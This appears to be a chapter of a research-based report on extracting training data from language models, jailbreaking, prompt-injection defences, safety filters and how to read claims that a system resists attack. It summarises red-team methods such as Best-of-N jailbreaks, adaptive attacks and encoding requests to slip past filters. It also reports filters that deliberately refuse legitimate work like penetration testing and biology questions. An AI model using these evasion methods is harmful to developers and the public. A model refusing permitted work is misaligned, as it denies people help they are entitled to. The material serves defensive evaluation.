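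The standard test found less than a quarter of the passages that the most lenient one found. Few of the lenient test's matches are likely to be coincidences, because extraction rates stayed close to zero on Wikipedia text written after the model's training. The standard test also undercounts more as models grow. The number of extractable passages in *The Great Gatsby* rose from 240 for the smallest Llama 2 model to 4,324 for the largest.

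### Choosing among candidate continuations

A novelist testing whether a model will reproduce her book can check each output against the text. Someone who has the first lines of another person's letter and wants the rest can only generate many candidates and guess which is real. Membership inference is meant to help with that guess by using the model's probabilities to estimate whether a text was in the training data.

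Al Sahili, Chehab and Tajeddine (2025), in *On the Effectiveness of Membership Inference in Targeted Data Extraction*, tested ten membership inference methods on GPT-Neo, a 2021 open model with 1.3 billion parameters, using 1,000 passages that each occurred only once in its training data. The model generated 20 continuations per passage, and each method picked the one it rated most likely to be real. Choosing the continuation to which the model gave the highest probability was right 50.8% of the time, and the best of the more elaborate methods was right 51.0% of the time.

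Nearly half of the attacker's chosen guesses would therefore be wrong, and the attacker could not tell which. To filter out wrong guesses, Al Sahili and colleagues rescored the top guesses and set a cut-off that let through 5% of the wrong ones. Their best method kept 40.9% of the right ones, compared with 37.2% for plain probability. Out of 1,000 guesses, that leaves about 208 right and 25 wrong. About nine in ten of the remaining guesses would be right, but the attacker would have discarded most of the correct ones.

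These figures favour the attacker, because the benchmark's creators chose passages that were fairly easy to extract. The attack also needs token probabilities.

### From GPT-2 to ChatGPT

Carlini and colleagues gave the first large demonstration of training data extraction in 2021, in *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models*. They generated a large amount of text with GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, and used membership inference to select 1,800 candidates. They confirmed that 604 of these were memorized training text, some of it containing people's names and contact details. At the time, many researchers assumed that a model trained on so much varied text would memorize very little of it.

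GPT-2 simply continued text, whereas ChatGPT was further trained to hold a conversation. When prompted with half a sentence, a chat model tends to comment on it or answer it, so the standard test usually fails even if the model has memorized the passage. In 2023, Nasr and colleagues got around this by asking ChatGPT to repeat one word forever. It sometimes stopped repeating the word and output training text instead. About $200 of queries yielded more than 10,000 distinct memorized passages. OpenAI's training data was secret, so the team counted a passage only if at least 50 tokens in a row matched a large collection of web text. Ahmed and colleagues note that the longest match was just over 4,000 characters.

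That attack is now mostly of historical interest. Ahmed and colleagues say it worked on earlier versions of ChatGPT, and it was erratic even on a model with no such protections. When Ko and colleagues sent 500 prompts of this type to Llama 2 70B, the model kept repeating the word in 22% of cases. In the other 78% it stopped repeating the word, but often produced meaningless text. Ko and colleagues noticed that training text appeared only after a run of tokens about which the model was very uncertain, and used the weights to search for inputs that cause such uncertainty. This raised the share of outputs with verbatim training text to as much as 22.2%. For chat models they also fine-tuned the weights first, which an attacker can't do under the fixed-weights assumption.

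### Thirteen books and four commercial models

The 2023 attack collected whatever the model happened to output. Ahmed and colleagues tested whether someone could extract a particular book from a commercial product. Between mid-August and mid-September 2025, they tried to extract thirteen books, eleven of them under copyright in the United States, from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 3. They used the ordinary APIs and did not see any probabilities.

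In the first of two phases, the researchers gave the model part of a book's opening, typically a sentence or two, and asked it to continue. They moved to the second phase only if the reply reproduced at least 60% of the rest of that opening in one unbroken run of words. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 3 complied without a jailbreak. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4.1 refused, so for those two the researchers used the Best-of-N jailbreak, which randomly alters the prompt and retries, up to 10,000 times.

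In the second phase, the researchers kept asking the model to continue, without supplying any of the book beyond the opening. They stopped when the model refused, its output indicated that the book had ended, or the query budget ran out.

They then measured how much of the book had come out. Software found every run of words that the output shared with the book, in the same order. It joined runs separated by one or two words and discarded anything shorter than 20 words. It then joined the remaining runs across gaps of up to ten words and discarded anything shorter than 100. If $m$ is the number of matching words left and $|B|$ the length of the book, then

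$$\text{near-verbatim recall} = \frac{m}{|B|}$$

The 100-word minimum makes coincidental matches very unlikely, but it also misses some real copying. GPT-4.1 wrote several scenes that closely follow the opening of *A Game of Thrones*, with the same characters and events, but its recall for that book was zero.

The best runs for *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* gave these results:

| Model | Jailbreak attempts | Recall | Longest block (words) | Cost of second phase |
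|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 258 | 95.8% | 6,658 | $119.97 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | none needed | 76.8% | 9,070 | $2.44 |
| Grok 3 | none needed | 70.3% | 6,337 | $8.16 |
| GPT-4.1 | 5,179 | 4.0% | 821 | $1.37 |

Claude 3.7 Sonnet reproduced over 94% of four books, two of them still in copyright (*Harry Potter* and *1984*), but most of the experiments gave a recall of 10% or less. For *The Duchess War*, a 2012 romance novel, none of the models got through the first phase. An earlier study had found that Llama 3.1 70B heavily memorized most of the thirteen books tested, so their average recall can't be used to estimate recall for an average book.

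A small percentage of a book can still be a lot of text. The 4.0% extracted from GPT-4.1 is about 3,200 words, and the 1.3% of *A Game of Thrones* extracted from Grok 3 is about 3,700. GPT-4.1's figure is low partly because the model refused to continue at the end of the first chapter. The researchers extracted more when they restarted at each chapter and retried after refusals, but that result isn't directly comparable because they gave the model the first sentence of every chapter.

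Ahmed and colleagues say the table does not rank the models. They tuned settings such as reply length separately for each model, partly to avoid output filters, and reported the single best run. A different setting for Gemini 2.5 Pro could change its recall a great deal. The results support the claim that extraction was possible from all four products, but not that Claude 3.7 Sonnet had memorized more than GPT-4.1.

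The researchers told the four companies on 9 September 2025 and waited 90 days before publishing. When the 90 days ended, the procedure still worked on some of the systems.

No one seems to have published a prompt-only test of this kind on the models that have since replaced these four. The closest work is *Alignment Whack-a-Mole* (2026), which covers 81 copyrighted books by 47 living or recent authors. It fine-tuned GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3.1 to expand plot summaries into full text, and reports that the models then produced verbatim passages. Because fine-tuning changes the weights, this result doesn't show what a customer could extract with prompts alone. It does suggest that a model's refusal to recite a book is weak evidence that the model hasn't memorized it.

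### Comparing with text the model never saw

Testing a model only on training text can't distinguish memorization from good guessing. Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026) illustrate this in *Extractable Memorization from First Principles* with a deliberately flawed test, in which they asked a chat model to repeat passages printed in the prompt. The model repeated training passages very reliably, which a careless tester could report as a high extraction rate, but it was just as reliable on passages that weren't in its training data.

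The same mistake occurs in more serious work. One published method searches for a short, odd-looking prompt that makes a model output a chosen sentence. Its inventors demonstrated it on hockey player Wayne Gretzky's line about missing every shot you don't take. Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues repeated this with Llama 2 13B, then used the method to make the same model output a sentence of similar length that basketball player Jalen Brunson said in 2026, long after the model was trained. The model may well have memorized Gretzky's line, but this method can't establish that, because it can also produce sentences that weren't in the training data.

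They propose a matched control. The tester collects text of the same kind that can't have been in the training data, puts it through the identical procedure, and uses its scores to decide how high a score has to be before it indicates memorization. With $N$ control passages, the evidence for a passage $s$ is

$$\hat{p}(s) = \frac{1 + \text{number of controls that score at least as high as } s}{N + 1}$$

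A small value means that hardly any unseen text scored as high as the passage being tested. With 5,000 unseen control texts, the smallest possible value is about 0.02%. At that cut-off, a tester who tries 5,000 unseen passages should still expect about one false alarm.

One study of OLMo 2 32B compared 5,000 Wikipedia passages from before the training cut-off with 5,000 control passages from the following year. With a ten-token target, the standard greedy test succeeded on 7.54% of the training passages and 1.84% of the control passages, a false-alarm rate about a quarter as high. Without the control, all 7.54% would have been counted as memorization. With a 50-token target, the rates were 0.74% and 0.04%, and the single control passage behind the 0.04% was in fact in the training data.

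A 50-token target gives better evidence than a ten-token one, although it appears ten times less productive under greedy decoding. When the test used the model's probabilities instead, with a false-alarm rate of about 0.1%, 2.64% of passages scored above what guessing explains for 50 tokens, compared with 1.06% for ten. A ten-token ending can be so predictable that the model had to assign it a probability of about 95% before the match counted, while about nine in a million was enough for 50 tokens.

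Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues also did this for whole books in Llama 3.1 70B. They paired each book with one the same author published after the model's training, such as *The Hunger Games* with *Sunrise on the Reaping*, and used the highest score in the later book as the threshold. They had to clean the text of *Sunrise on the Reaping* because it repeatedly quotes Edgar Allan Poe's "The Raven", which the model had memorized. By this measure, the model had memorized 68.5% of *The Da Vinci Code*, 53.3% of *The Hunger Games* and almost none of the thriller *Killer Instinct*.

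The thresholds were between $10^{-27}$ and $10^{-21}$. Someone sending a thousand queries a second would need almost seven times the age of the universe to have a 95% chance of seeing a passage with probability $10^{-21}$. The researchers therefore call text "extractable" only if it passes the matched comparison and someone could get it with a realistic number of queries. Within 100,000 queries, only 12.3% of *The Da Vinci Code* was extractable exactly, or 18.7% with up to five edits.

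The threshold rests on the best score in a single other book, and another control book might have scored higher. The researchers who set it acknowledge that it carries no guaranteed false-alarm rate. But 55.6% of *The Da Vinci Code* still passes when the required score is 100,000 times higher, so the finding doesn't depend on the exact value. Other researchers conclude from such comparisons that extraction is unreliable evidence, because models sometimes complete text they never saw. The reply is that this "unseen" text often had close copies in the training data, and that a passage scoring far above its controls is still good evidence.

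A matched control is harder to run on commercial products because most show few or no probabilities. Ahmed and colleagues used a novel published on 31 July 2025, after all four models had been trained, and none of the models passed the first phase with it. One book is a weak control, and their conclusion depends more on the length of the matches.

The novelist's best control is probably the unpublished draft of her next book, which is in much the same style. She should send it only under terms that forbid training on it. A 90,000-word novel contains about 2,370 targets of 50 tokens. If she splits her 100,000 queries evenly between the novel and an equally long draft, each target gets 21 tries, which gives her a 95% chance of catching a passage only if Tern reproduces it at least 13% of the time. If she tests only 200 targets from each text, each gets 250 tries, which gives her the same chance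 of catching a passage that Tern reproduces only 1.2% of the time. The smaller set covers less of the book, so she should pick the targets at random rather than choose her most quotable lines.

### Is verbatim memorization overrated?

Mireshghallah and Li argue that the danger of models reproducing their pre-training data is overstated. They cite research finding that text which appeared fewer than four times in training poses no significant privacy, security or copyright risk. Developers train on huge, varied datasets and pass through them only a few times, so models retain little of most passages. As a model gets better at language, it has less need to store exact wording because it can encode general patterns instead. They found that 48.4% of the privacy papers they surveyed were about training-data leakage, which they consider a misuse of effort.

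Much of the evidence above supports them. The 0.74% rate on Wikipedia is low, and most of the book experiments extracted little. *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models* (2026) describes an attempt to extract *Sandman Slim*, a novel by Richard Kadrey, from a Llama model that had certainly been trained on it. Prompts of various lengths produced plausible prose but nothing close to the real text, although the same procedure had worked for *Harry Potter*.

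Popularity probably explains most of the difference. A famous book appears in the training data many times, as whole copies and as quotations on fan sites, while a little-read one may appear only once. If so, the book results fit the explanation that Mireshghallah and Li give but contradict their statement that there is no significant copyright risk. That statement applies only to rarely repeated text, and the most valuable books are repeated most.

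Repetition isn't necessary for extraction either. Al Sahili and colleagues used 1,000 passages that each occurred once in the training data, and GPT-Neo's top guess was right for about half of them. Those passages came from a set chosen to be easy to extract, so the result doesn't show how often a single occurrence is enough.

The argument is stronger for privacy. A tenant's telephone number typically appears on a page or two, and in the earlier measurements on the Enron emails, models rarely reproduced addresses that occurred only once. Mireshghallah and Li make an exception for fine-tuning, where the dataset is small and the model sees it repeatedly, and the evidence supports this. Al Sahili and colleagues fine-tuned two small recent models on emails containing phone numbers. Given the text before a number that had appeared once, one model produced the number 33.5% of the time and the other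 44.8%.

### What extraction has meant in court

Copyright law gives the owner of a work control over copies of it, and a dispute about a language model can concern two possible copies. One is the text a user extracts, and the other is the model itself, if its weights encode the work closely enough to count as a copy. In the United States, a developer can claim fair use, an exception that allows some copying without permission, for instance when the use gives the work a new purpose. Developers argue that training does this, but the argument is much weaker for a model that returns the work word for word.

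In June 2025, two American judges found, in *Bartz v. Anthropic* and *Kadrey v. Meta*, that training a language model can be fair use, with limits. The limit in *Bartz* was that acquiring the books unlawfully could still infringe copyright, and Anthropic later agreed to a settlement. In *Kadrey*, the judge ruled for Meta. Ahmed and colleagues point out that both judges noted the plaintiffs had not brought convincing evidence that the models could output copies of their books. The rulings therefore leave open what a court would decide if it had such evidence.

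A German court went further in *GEMA v. OpenAI*, a case brought by a music royalty society. It found that both the extracted text and the text memorized inside the model can be infringing copies. OpenAI was appealing the ruling when Ahmed and colleagues published in January 2026, so it may not stand.

If German law continues to treat memorized text in the weights as a copy, the relevant figure for *The Da Vinci Code* in Llama 3.1 70B is about 68.5%, even though nobody could extract most of that text. A court that considers only outputs would use the 12.3% figure, or perhaps a lower one, since few users will send 100,000 queries.

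How easily the text was extracted may also matter. In the German case, simple prompts were enough. A developer can reasonably argue that someone who makes 5,179 attempts to get past a refusal isn't an ordinary user, and that it took reasonable steps to prevent copying. Google and xAI could not argue this about the first phase of the book study, in which their models complied immediately. Developers can also point out that extracting *Harry Potter* from Claude for $120 costs more than buying the book. This affects how much money the author loses, but not whether the model contains the book.

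Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues write that papers on extraction are now often cited in lawsuits without regard to whether the procedure was valid. Extracting one book is also poor evidence that another can be extracted. *Kadrey v. Meta* is named after Richard Kadrey, but attempts to extract his book *Sandman Slim* from the Llama model failed.

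## Judging a claim that a system resists these attacks

Sooner or later, a developer will tell the novelist or the lettings agency that its product resists attacks like these. The claim is often a single number, such as 99% of attacks blocked, and the number can be accurate and still mean very little. Six questions help to find out what it covers:

- Which threat model does the claim assume? A product that refuses weapons questions may still send a tenant's address to anyone who emails the agency.
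- What was the attackers' budget, in attempts, hours, money and accounts?
- Who attacked the system? Hired outsiders, the developer's own staff and a script that replays old jailbreaks will find different things.
- Who or what judged the answers, and how often was that judge wrong?
- What does the protection cost ordinary users in refused requests, delay and money?
- Did the attackers know how the defence worked, and could they adapt to it?

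### Where protection can sit

An attacker who can't change the weights may also face obstacles around the model, and each obstacle affects the three harms differently.

| Safeguard | Unsafe content | Private information | Training data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input filter | Blocks requests it recognises as harmful | Catches some instructions hidden in emails, but not a polite request for an address | Little use, because "continue this passage" is an ordinary request |
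| Output filter | Can block a harmful answer to a disguised request | Can spot a phone number, but not whether the reader is entitled to it | Blocks copies of texts the developer has indexed |
| Monitor on internal signals | Flags patterns that accompany harmful answers | Helps only if the developer trains it for this | Helps only if the developer trains it for this |
| Account controls | Limit attempts and close accounts | Work against a prying user, not against an outsider who sends emails | Limit the number of queries |
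| Limits on tools | Stop actions, not text | Can close the route by which data leaves | Stop the model copying from the web, but not from its weights |

The agency can add filters of its own and restrict Tern's tools, but only the developer can read Tern's internal signals, the activations that the model computes anyway. The simplest monitor, a linear probe, multiplies each activation by a learned number, adds up the results and turns the total into a probability of harm:

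$$p_t = \sigma(w \cdot a_t + b)$$

Here $a_t$ stands for the activations at token $t$, $w$ and $b$ are learned, and $\sigma$ maps any number into the range from 0 to 1. Probes are appealing because they take little compute. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) estimate in *Constitutional Classifiers++* that a probe on an open model with 27 billion parameters needs about 377,000 operations per token, while a small separate filter model needs about 8 billion.

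Limits on tools don't depend on recognising an attack. Some systems fix the list of actions before the model reads any outside text. If a staff member asks Tern to summarise the morning's post, the plan is to read and summarise, and no email can add "send" to it. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, left such systems out of their tests because the attacks would be certain to fail in most of their scenarios. They add that the approach suits a limited range of tasks and makes an assistant noticeably less useful. For example, Tern couldn't fix its actions in advance if asked to "do what the landlord asks in his email".

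### Why a filter for exact copies misses near-copies

The simplest output filter for training data blocks any reply that shares, say, 50 consecutive tokens with an index of protected text. This is quick, because the software only has to look up runs of tokens in the index. But a single different token ends a run. If every fortieth token of a reply differs from the protected text, no matching run is longer than 39 tokens, and the filter passes a reply that is 97.5% identical. Models make such changes without being asked, as Llama 2 did when it put an extra space after a dash in *The Great Gatsby*.

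Shortening the run to ten tokens would catch more copies but also block stock phrases, contract clauses and fair quotations. Allowing for a few edits is better, though the software then has to compare each reply with many similar texts. Neither change does much to block a phone number, which is only a few tokens long.

The filter can also reveal what is in the index. If Tern's replies break off whenever they reach sentences from the novelist's published book, but never at sentences from her unpublished draft, she learns that the book is in the index.

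### Twelve defences, attacked a second time

In October 2025, Nasr and colleagues, a team that included staff from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, retested 12 published defences. Most of the original evaluations had reported attack success rates close to zero. The new attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences.

The defences were of four kinds. Spotlighting, Prompt Sandwiching and RPO add text to the prompt. Circuit Breakers, StruQ and MetaSecAlign train the model on examples of attacks. Protect AI, PromptGuard, PIGuard and Model Armor are separate detectors. Data Sentinel and MELON run a hidden check. MELON runs the model a second time without the user's request and flags a possible attack if the model still tries to take the same actions.

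Nasr and colleagues automated most of their adaptive attacks, using programs that score each response and write the next attempt from the best ones so far. For each defence, they picked the attack they expected to work best. They also held a contest with more than 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes. The table covers seven of the defences, used to protect Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro against prompt injection. The fixed attack is a standard template from the AgentDojo benchmark.

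| Defence | Ordinary tasks completed | Fixed attack succeeds | Adaptive search succeeds | Median tries when it does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74% | 30% | 100% | 13 |
| Spotlighting | 75% | 28% | 99% | 14 |
| Prompt Sandwiching | 73% | 21% | 95% | 14 |
| PromptGuard | 72% | 26% | 94% | 21 |
| Model Armor | 59% | 28% | 90% | 22 |
| Protect AI | 39% | 15% | 90% | 30 |
| MELON | 58% | 0% | 89% | 20 |
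| PIGuard | 39% | 0% | 71% | 46 |

The other five defences did no better. The attack success rate against MetaSecAlign rose from 2% to 96%. RPO failed 98% of the time, and Circuit Breakers and StruQ failed in every case. Against Data Sentinel, the attack switched the model to a different task, which the model did with over 80% accuracy, about as well as with no defence.

A low success rate for a fixed attack may not be due to the defence. The template never worked on GPT-5 Mini, with or without protection, while the adaptive search succeeded against the unprotected model 75% of the time. A useless filter tested on GPT-5 Mini with only the template would therefore appear to block every attack. A published success rate from a fixed set of attacks is best read as the minimum an attacker can expect to achieve.

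The retest's threat model is generous to the attacker. The search program had up to 800 queries per case and access to the detectors' confidence scores, which real attackers often lack. On Llama 3.3 70B, the search succeeded against MELON 76% of the time with no knowledge of the defence and 95% with full knowledge. Some combinations of model and defence partly resisted the search. For example, Spotlighting lowered the success rate on GPT-5 Mini from 75% to 47%. Nasr and colleagues expect that more queries would overcome this model's resistance, but they did not test it.

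The people in the contest did not know that a defence might be present, but at least one of them succeeded on each of the 29 scenarios that the search program also attacked. The program succeeded on 69% and the best individual on 75%. Nasr and colleagues checked the successful attacks by hand. This was necessary because one of their own attack programs had learned to raise its score by repeating a phrase many times, which proved nothing about the defence.

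The number of tries matters to the agency because its attacker can send perhaps twenty emails. Against PIGuard, more than half of the successful searches needed more tries than that. But the attacker could develop the email on a similar product that he controls and send the agency only the finished version. PIGuard also nearly halved the number of ordinary tasks that Gemini completed, so the agency would lose much of the system's usefulness in exchange for a delay.

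### Constitutional Classifiers in 2025 and 2026

Anthropic has published unusually detailed tests of its own filters. It calls them Constitutional Classifiers because a language model generates their training examples from a "constitution", a written list of permitted and forbidden content. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes a version with one filter for requests and another for replies, and the second can cut a reply off partway.

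Of the 405 people invited to attack a prototype, an estimated 183 were active. Participants received a description of the system and ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and could earn up to $15,000 for a jailbreak that got all ten answered. They spent an estimated 4,720 hours (90% interval 3,242 to 7,417). None of the 113 reports got all ten answers with even half the detail that an unprotected model gives. Nine got more than six answers at that level, and none got more than five in full detail.

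The prototype refused about 44% of the traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service. The paper also reports that a later version raised refusals by only 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 extra refusals in 5,000 conversations, but the researchers tested that version with automated attacks instead of people. The thousands of hours of human testing and the 0.38 figure therefore describe different systems.

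The count of nine probably overstates the harm, because most of the highest-scoring reports exploited the grading with harmless rewordings or very long answers. But the count also leaves out one report that appeared to get everything answered. The researchers traced that report's success to a fault in the surrounding software, which let through up to 128 tokens after a filter had triggered. Excluding it is fair when judging the filters alone, but an attacker on a real product could benefit from a failure in any part of the system.

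A public trial followed in February 2025. The Decoder (2025) quotes an Anthropic researcher as saying that someone had passed all eight levels after about 3,700 hours of collective effort. Nobody had found a universal jailbreak by then, but Anthropic later reported one. Cunningham and colleagues, also at Anthropic, then tested the same design and found four jailbreaks that got all eight of their questions answered at half detail, after an average of 27 hours of work.

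Their replacement reads each reply together with the request, since some answers look harmless on their own. In the final version, a probe checks every exchange on Claude Sonnet 4.5 and sends the most suspicious 5.5% to a separate filter model, and the decision uses both scores. In the table, a serious jailbreak is one that got at least six of the eight questions answered at half detail.

| Version | Serious jailbreaks | Attackers' queries | Real traffic refused | Computing cost of the filters |
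|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate filters for request and reply | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% | 100 |
| One filter that reads both | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% | 150 |
| Cheap filter, then a better one | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% | 28 |
| Probe, then a filter | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% | 3.5 |

Attackers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the final version. They found one serious jailbreak, after 30 hours, and no universal one. "Universal" here means working on all eight questions, but a footnote in the same paper describes it as working on a majority. The serious jailbreak worked on six, so it would be universal by the footnote's wording. That is also 75%, the threshold that Timm and colleagues chose.

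The evidence that the final version is the most robust is weaker than the table suggests. If that version were as vulnerable as the oldest design, testers would still find at most one serious jailbreak in 198,000 queries about 12% of the time. The results also depend on the choice of attackers. Participants in the bounty programme found no universal jailbreak for the third version, but outside experts did, with considerable effort and automated tools.

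The new system also refuses only about a third fewer requests than the older design in a like-for-like comparison. Cunningham and colleagues compare their refusal rate of 0.05% with the 0.38% from 2025, but their own copy of the older design refused 0.073%. The larger improvement is in computation, which fell by more than 95%.

### What a wrongly refused request is

A refusal rate of 0.05% is one request in 2,000. Suppose, for illustration, that one request in 100,000 is harmful. Out of a million requests, the filter refuses 500, of which at most ten can be harmful. The other 490 or more come from people who did nothing wrong, and these refusals are not spread evenly. If chemistry and biology make up 1% of traffic and all the refusals fall there, scientists and students in those fields have 5% of their requests refused. Sharma and colleagues found that false alarms rose more noticeably on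 chemistry questions.

A filter scores each exchange and blocks those above a threshold. Lowering the threshold stops more harmful requests but also more harmless ones. Anthropic deliberately sets it low enough to block some requests that are probably harmless, and calls this band the "safety margin". It made the margin much wider for Claude Fable 5 than for any earlier launch. An attacker who fools the filter slightly then gets material from within the margin, which is of little use, and needs a much better jailbreak to reach the dangerous material.

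The margin makes it hard to decide which refusals to count as wrong. Anthropic sorts cybersecurity requests into four classes. It intends to block prohibited uses, such as ransomware, and high-risk work, such as penetration testing, which professionals do legally every day. It also deliberately blocks a large share of low-risk work. It considers a block a likely false alarm only in the benign class, which includes debugging. When Fable 5 refuses a penetration tester's request, the filter is therefore working as designed, and a developer could leave that refusal out of its error rate.

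Outside testers quickly ran into the margin. According to *Claude’s Benchmark Problems*, an article on DeepLearning.AI's site, Fable 5's accuracy on a set of graduate-level science questions fell from 93.18% to 55.56%. On another test, the pass rate was 22.8% for tasks Fable 5 answered itself and 17.6% for tasks its safeguards diverted to the weaker Claude Opus 4.8. The article notes that neither kind of score is a conclusive measure of how good the model is, since the public can't use the version without filters.

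At launch, Fable 5 blocked almost all questions about biology. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), published in August, describes a retrained filter that reduced the number of biology requests handed to a weaker model by about 85% in the company's own tests. Virology, toxicology and molecular design requests still go to the weaker model, and Anthropic plans to give verified professionals separate access. A developer can block fewer harmless requests by moving the filter's threshold, which also helps attackers, or by training the filter to better distinguish harmless requests from harmful ones, without necessarily helping attackers. Anthropic says it did the second and checked that the new filter still generally catches harmful requests, but it gives no rate for this, so readers can't tell whether the change also helped attackers.

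### What the UK AI Security Institute has found

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tests the safeguards of several companies, so its results are a useful check on what the companies report about themselves. In December 2025, AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* stated that AISI was still finding vulnerabilities in every system it tested. For certain kinds of malicious request, it also reported a 40-fold difference in the expert effort needed to jailbreak two models released six months apart.

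Safeguards can improve a great deal in half a year, but breaking some of the improved models still took an expert only seven hours, about one working day. The improvement is also uneven. Davies, speaking for the institute, said that one company's latest model might take his team 30 minutes to break, while another's might take five hours. Anyone claiming that "frontier models" now resist jailbreaks therefore has to name the model and the kind of request.

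### Why filtering cannot be complete, and why it may still pay

Two theoretical papers argue that no filter can catch everything. *LLM Censorship* (Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues, 2023) assumes a filter that classifies text by its meaning and a model that can rewrite text by a rule $g$ that the user supplies. If the user can reverse $g$, the model can deliver a forbidden answer $y$ as the string $g(y)$, which looks harmless or meaningless, and the user can recover $y$ from it. A filter that has only the string must either let it through or block a lot of harmless text that it can't decode.

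Their other main argument, which needs no code, is that a person can split a forbidden task into questions that are each acceptable, ask them separately and combine the answers. A filter that judges one exchange at a time has no basis for blocking any of them.

Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, assume that the filter has less computing power than the model it protects and sees only text. They also make standard cryptographic assumptions, including that some puzzles take at least a set amount of computation to solve. An attacker could then wrap a harmful request in a puzzle that the model can solve but the filter can't. They prove that models exist for which no efficient input filter can tell such requests from harmless ones, and that filtering outputs is also intractable in some settings. They conclude that safety can't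 come entirely from filters outside the model.

These proofs are about the worst case, and a defender can look for defenses that their premises don't cover. A filter can refuse text it can't read, though this would hinder programmers who work with encoded data. It can also read the request along with the reply, and the request may contain the rule. A monitor on activations falls outside the premise of Ball and colleagues, because it reads signals from a model that has already solved the puzzle. Their theorem therefore doesn't rule out such a monitor, but nobody has proved that one works.

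Disguise can also make the answer worse. Cunningham and colleagues tested Claude Opus 4 on difficult science questions under two attacks that used disguise, and its accuracy fell from 74.2% to 49% under one and 32.3% under the other. Newer models may lose less accuracy. The argument about split questions still holds, because each exchange really is acceptable. Only monitoring across a person's conversations can help there, and a person may be able to evade it by opening more than one account.

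Anthropic concedes that full robustness is probably impossible and aims to make jailbreaks expensive. This can be worthwhile because many attackers have little money or patience. The test by Timm and colleagues shows that the price of a jailbreak can differ greatly between products. Sharma and colleagues offer a simple model in which an attacker gets a detailed answer to each step of a harmful project with probability 0.6, the share that their most successful participant achieved. For a ten-step project, the chance of getting detailed answers to every step is $0.6^{10}$, or about 0.6%. They call the model illustrative, and it is optimistic because it treats the steps as independent and ignores that an attacker may find the missing answers elsewhere.

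The weak point of the cost argument is that only the first attacker has to pay for a jailbreak, which others can then reuse. A high price therefore protects the public only if the developer also finds and closes jailbreaks quickly. The tenant is in a better position because the agency doesn't need a filter that understands every email if Tern can't send anything without approval. Neither theoretical argument applies to a tool that Tern doesn't have.

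### A claim, marked up

Suppose that Tern's developer sends the agency this invented announcement:

> Tern's new safeguards block 99.2% of jailbreaks. Our experts spent 500 hours attacking them and found no universal jailbreak, while refusals rose by only 0.1%. Your tenants' data is safe.

| The claim | What is missing |
|---|---|
| "block 99.2% of jailbreaks" | Which jailbreaks, how many tries each, and who judged the answers. If the test was a fixed list of 1,000, eight got through, and anyone can reuse those eight. Nothing indicates that anybody adapted an attack to the new safeguards. |
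| "Our experts" | Whether they were employees or outsiders, and whether they knew how the filters work. |
| "500 hours" | Whether one person worked for three months or 50 people for a day or so each, and whether the developer closed their accounts when they were caught, as it would a stranger's. |
| "no universal jailbreak" | How many questions, on what subjects, and how many a jailbreak had to get answered. Narrower jailbreaks may have turned up. |
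| "refusals rose by only 0.1%" | Whether this means 0.1 percentage points or a thousandth of the old rate, whether it covers all customers or those who ask about chemistry, and whether the experts attacked this same version. |
| "Your tenants' data is safe" | Any evidence at all. The rest of the announcement concerns users who type harmful requests. The agency needs the number of test emails sent to a copy of its mailbox, the number that got an invented tenant's address out, and a list of what Tern can send without approval. |
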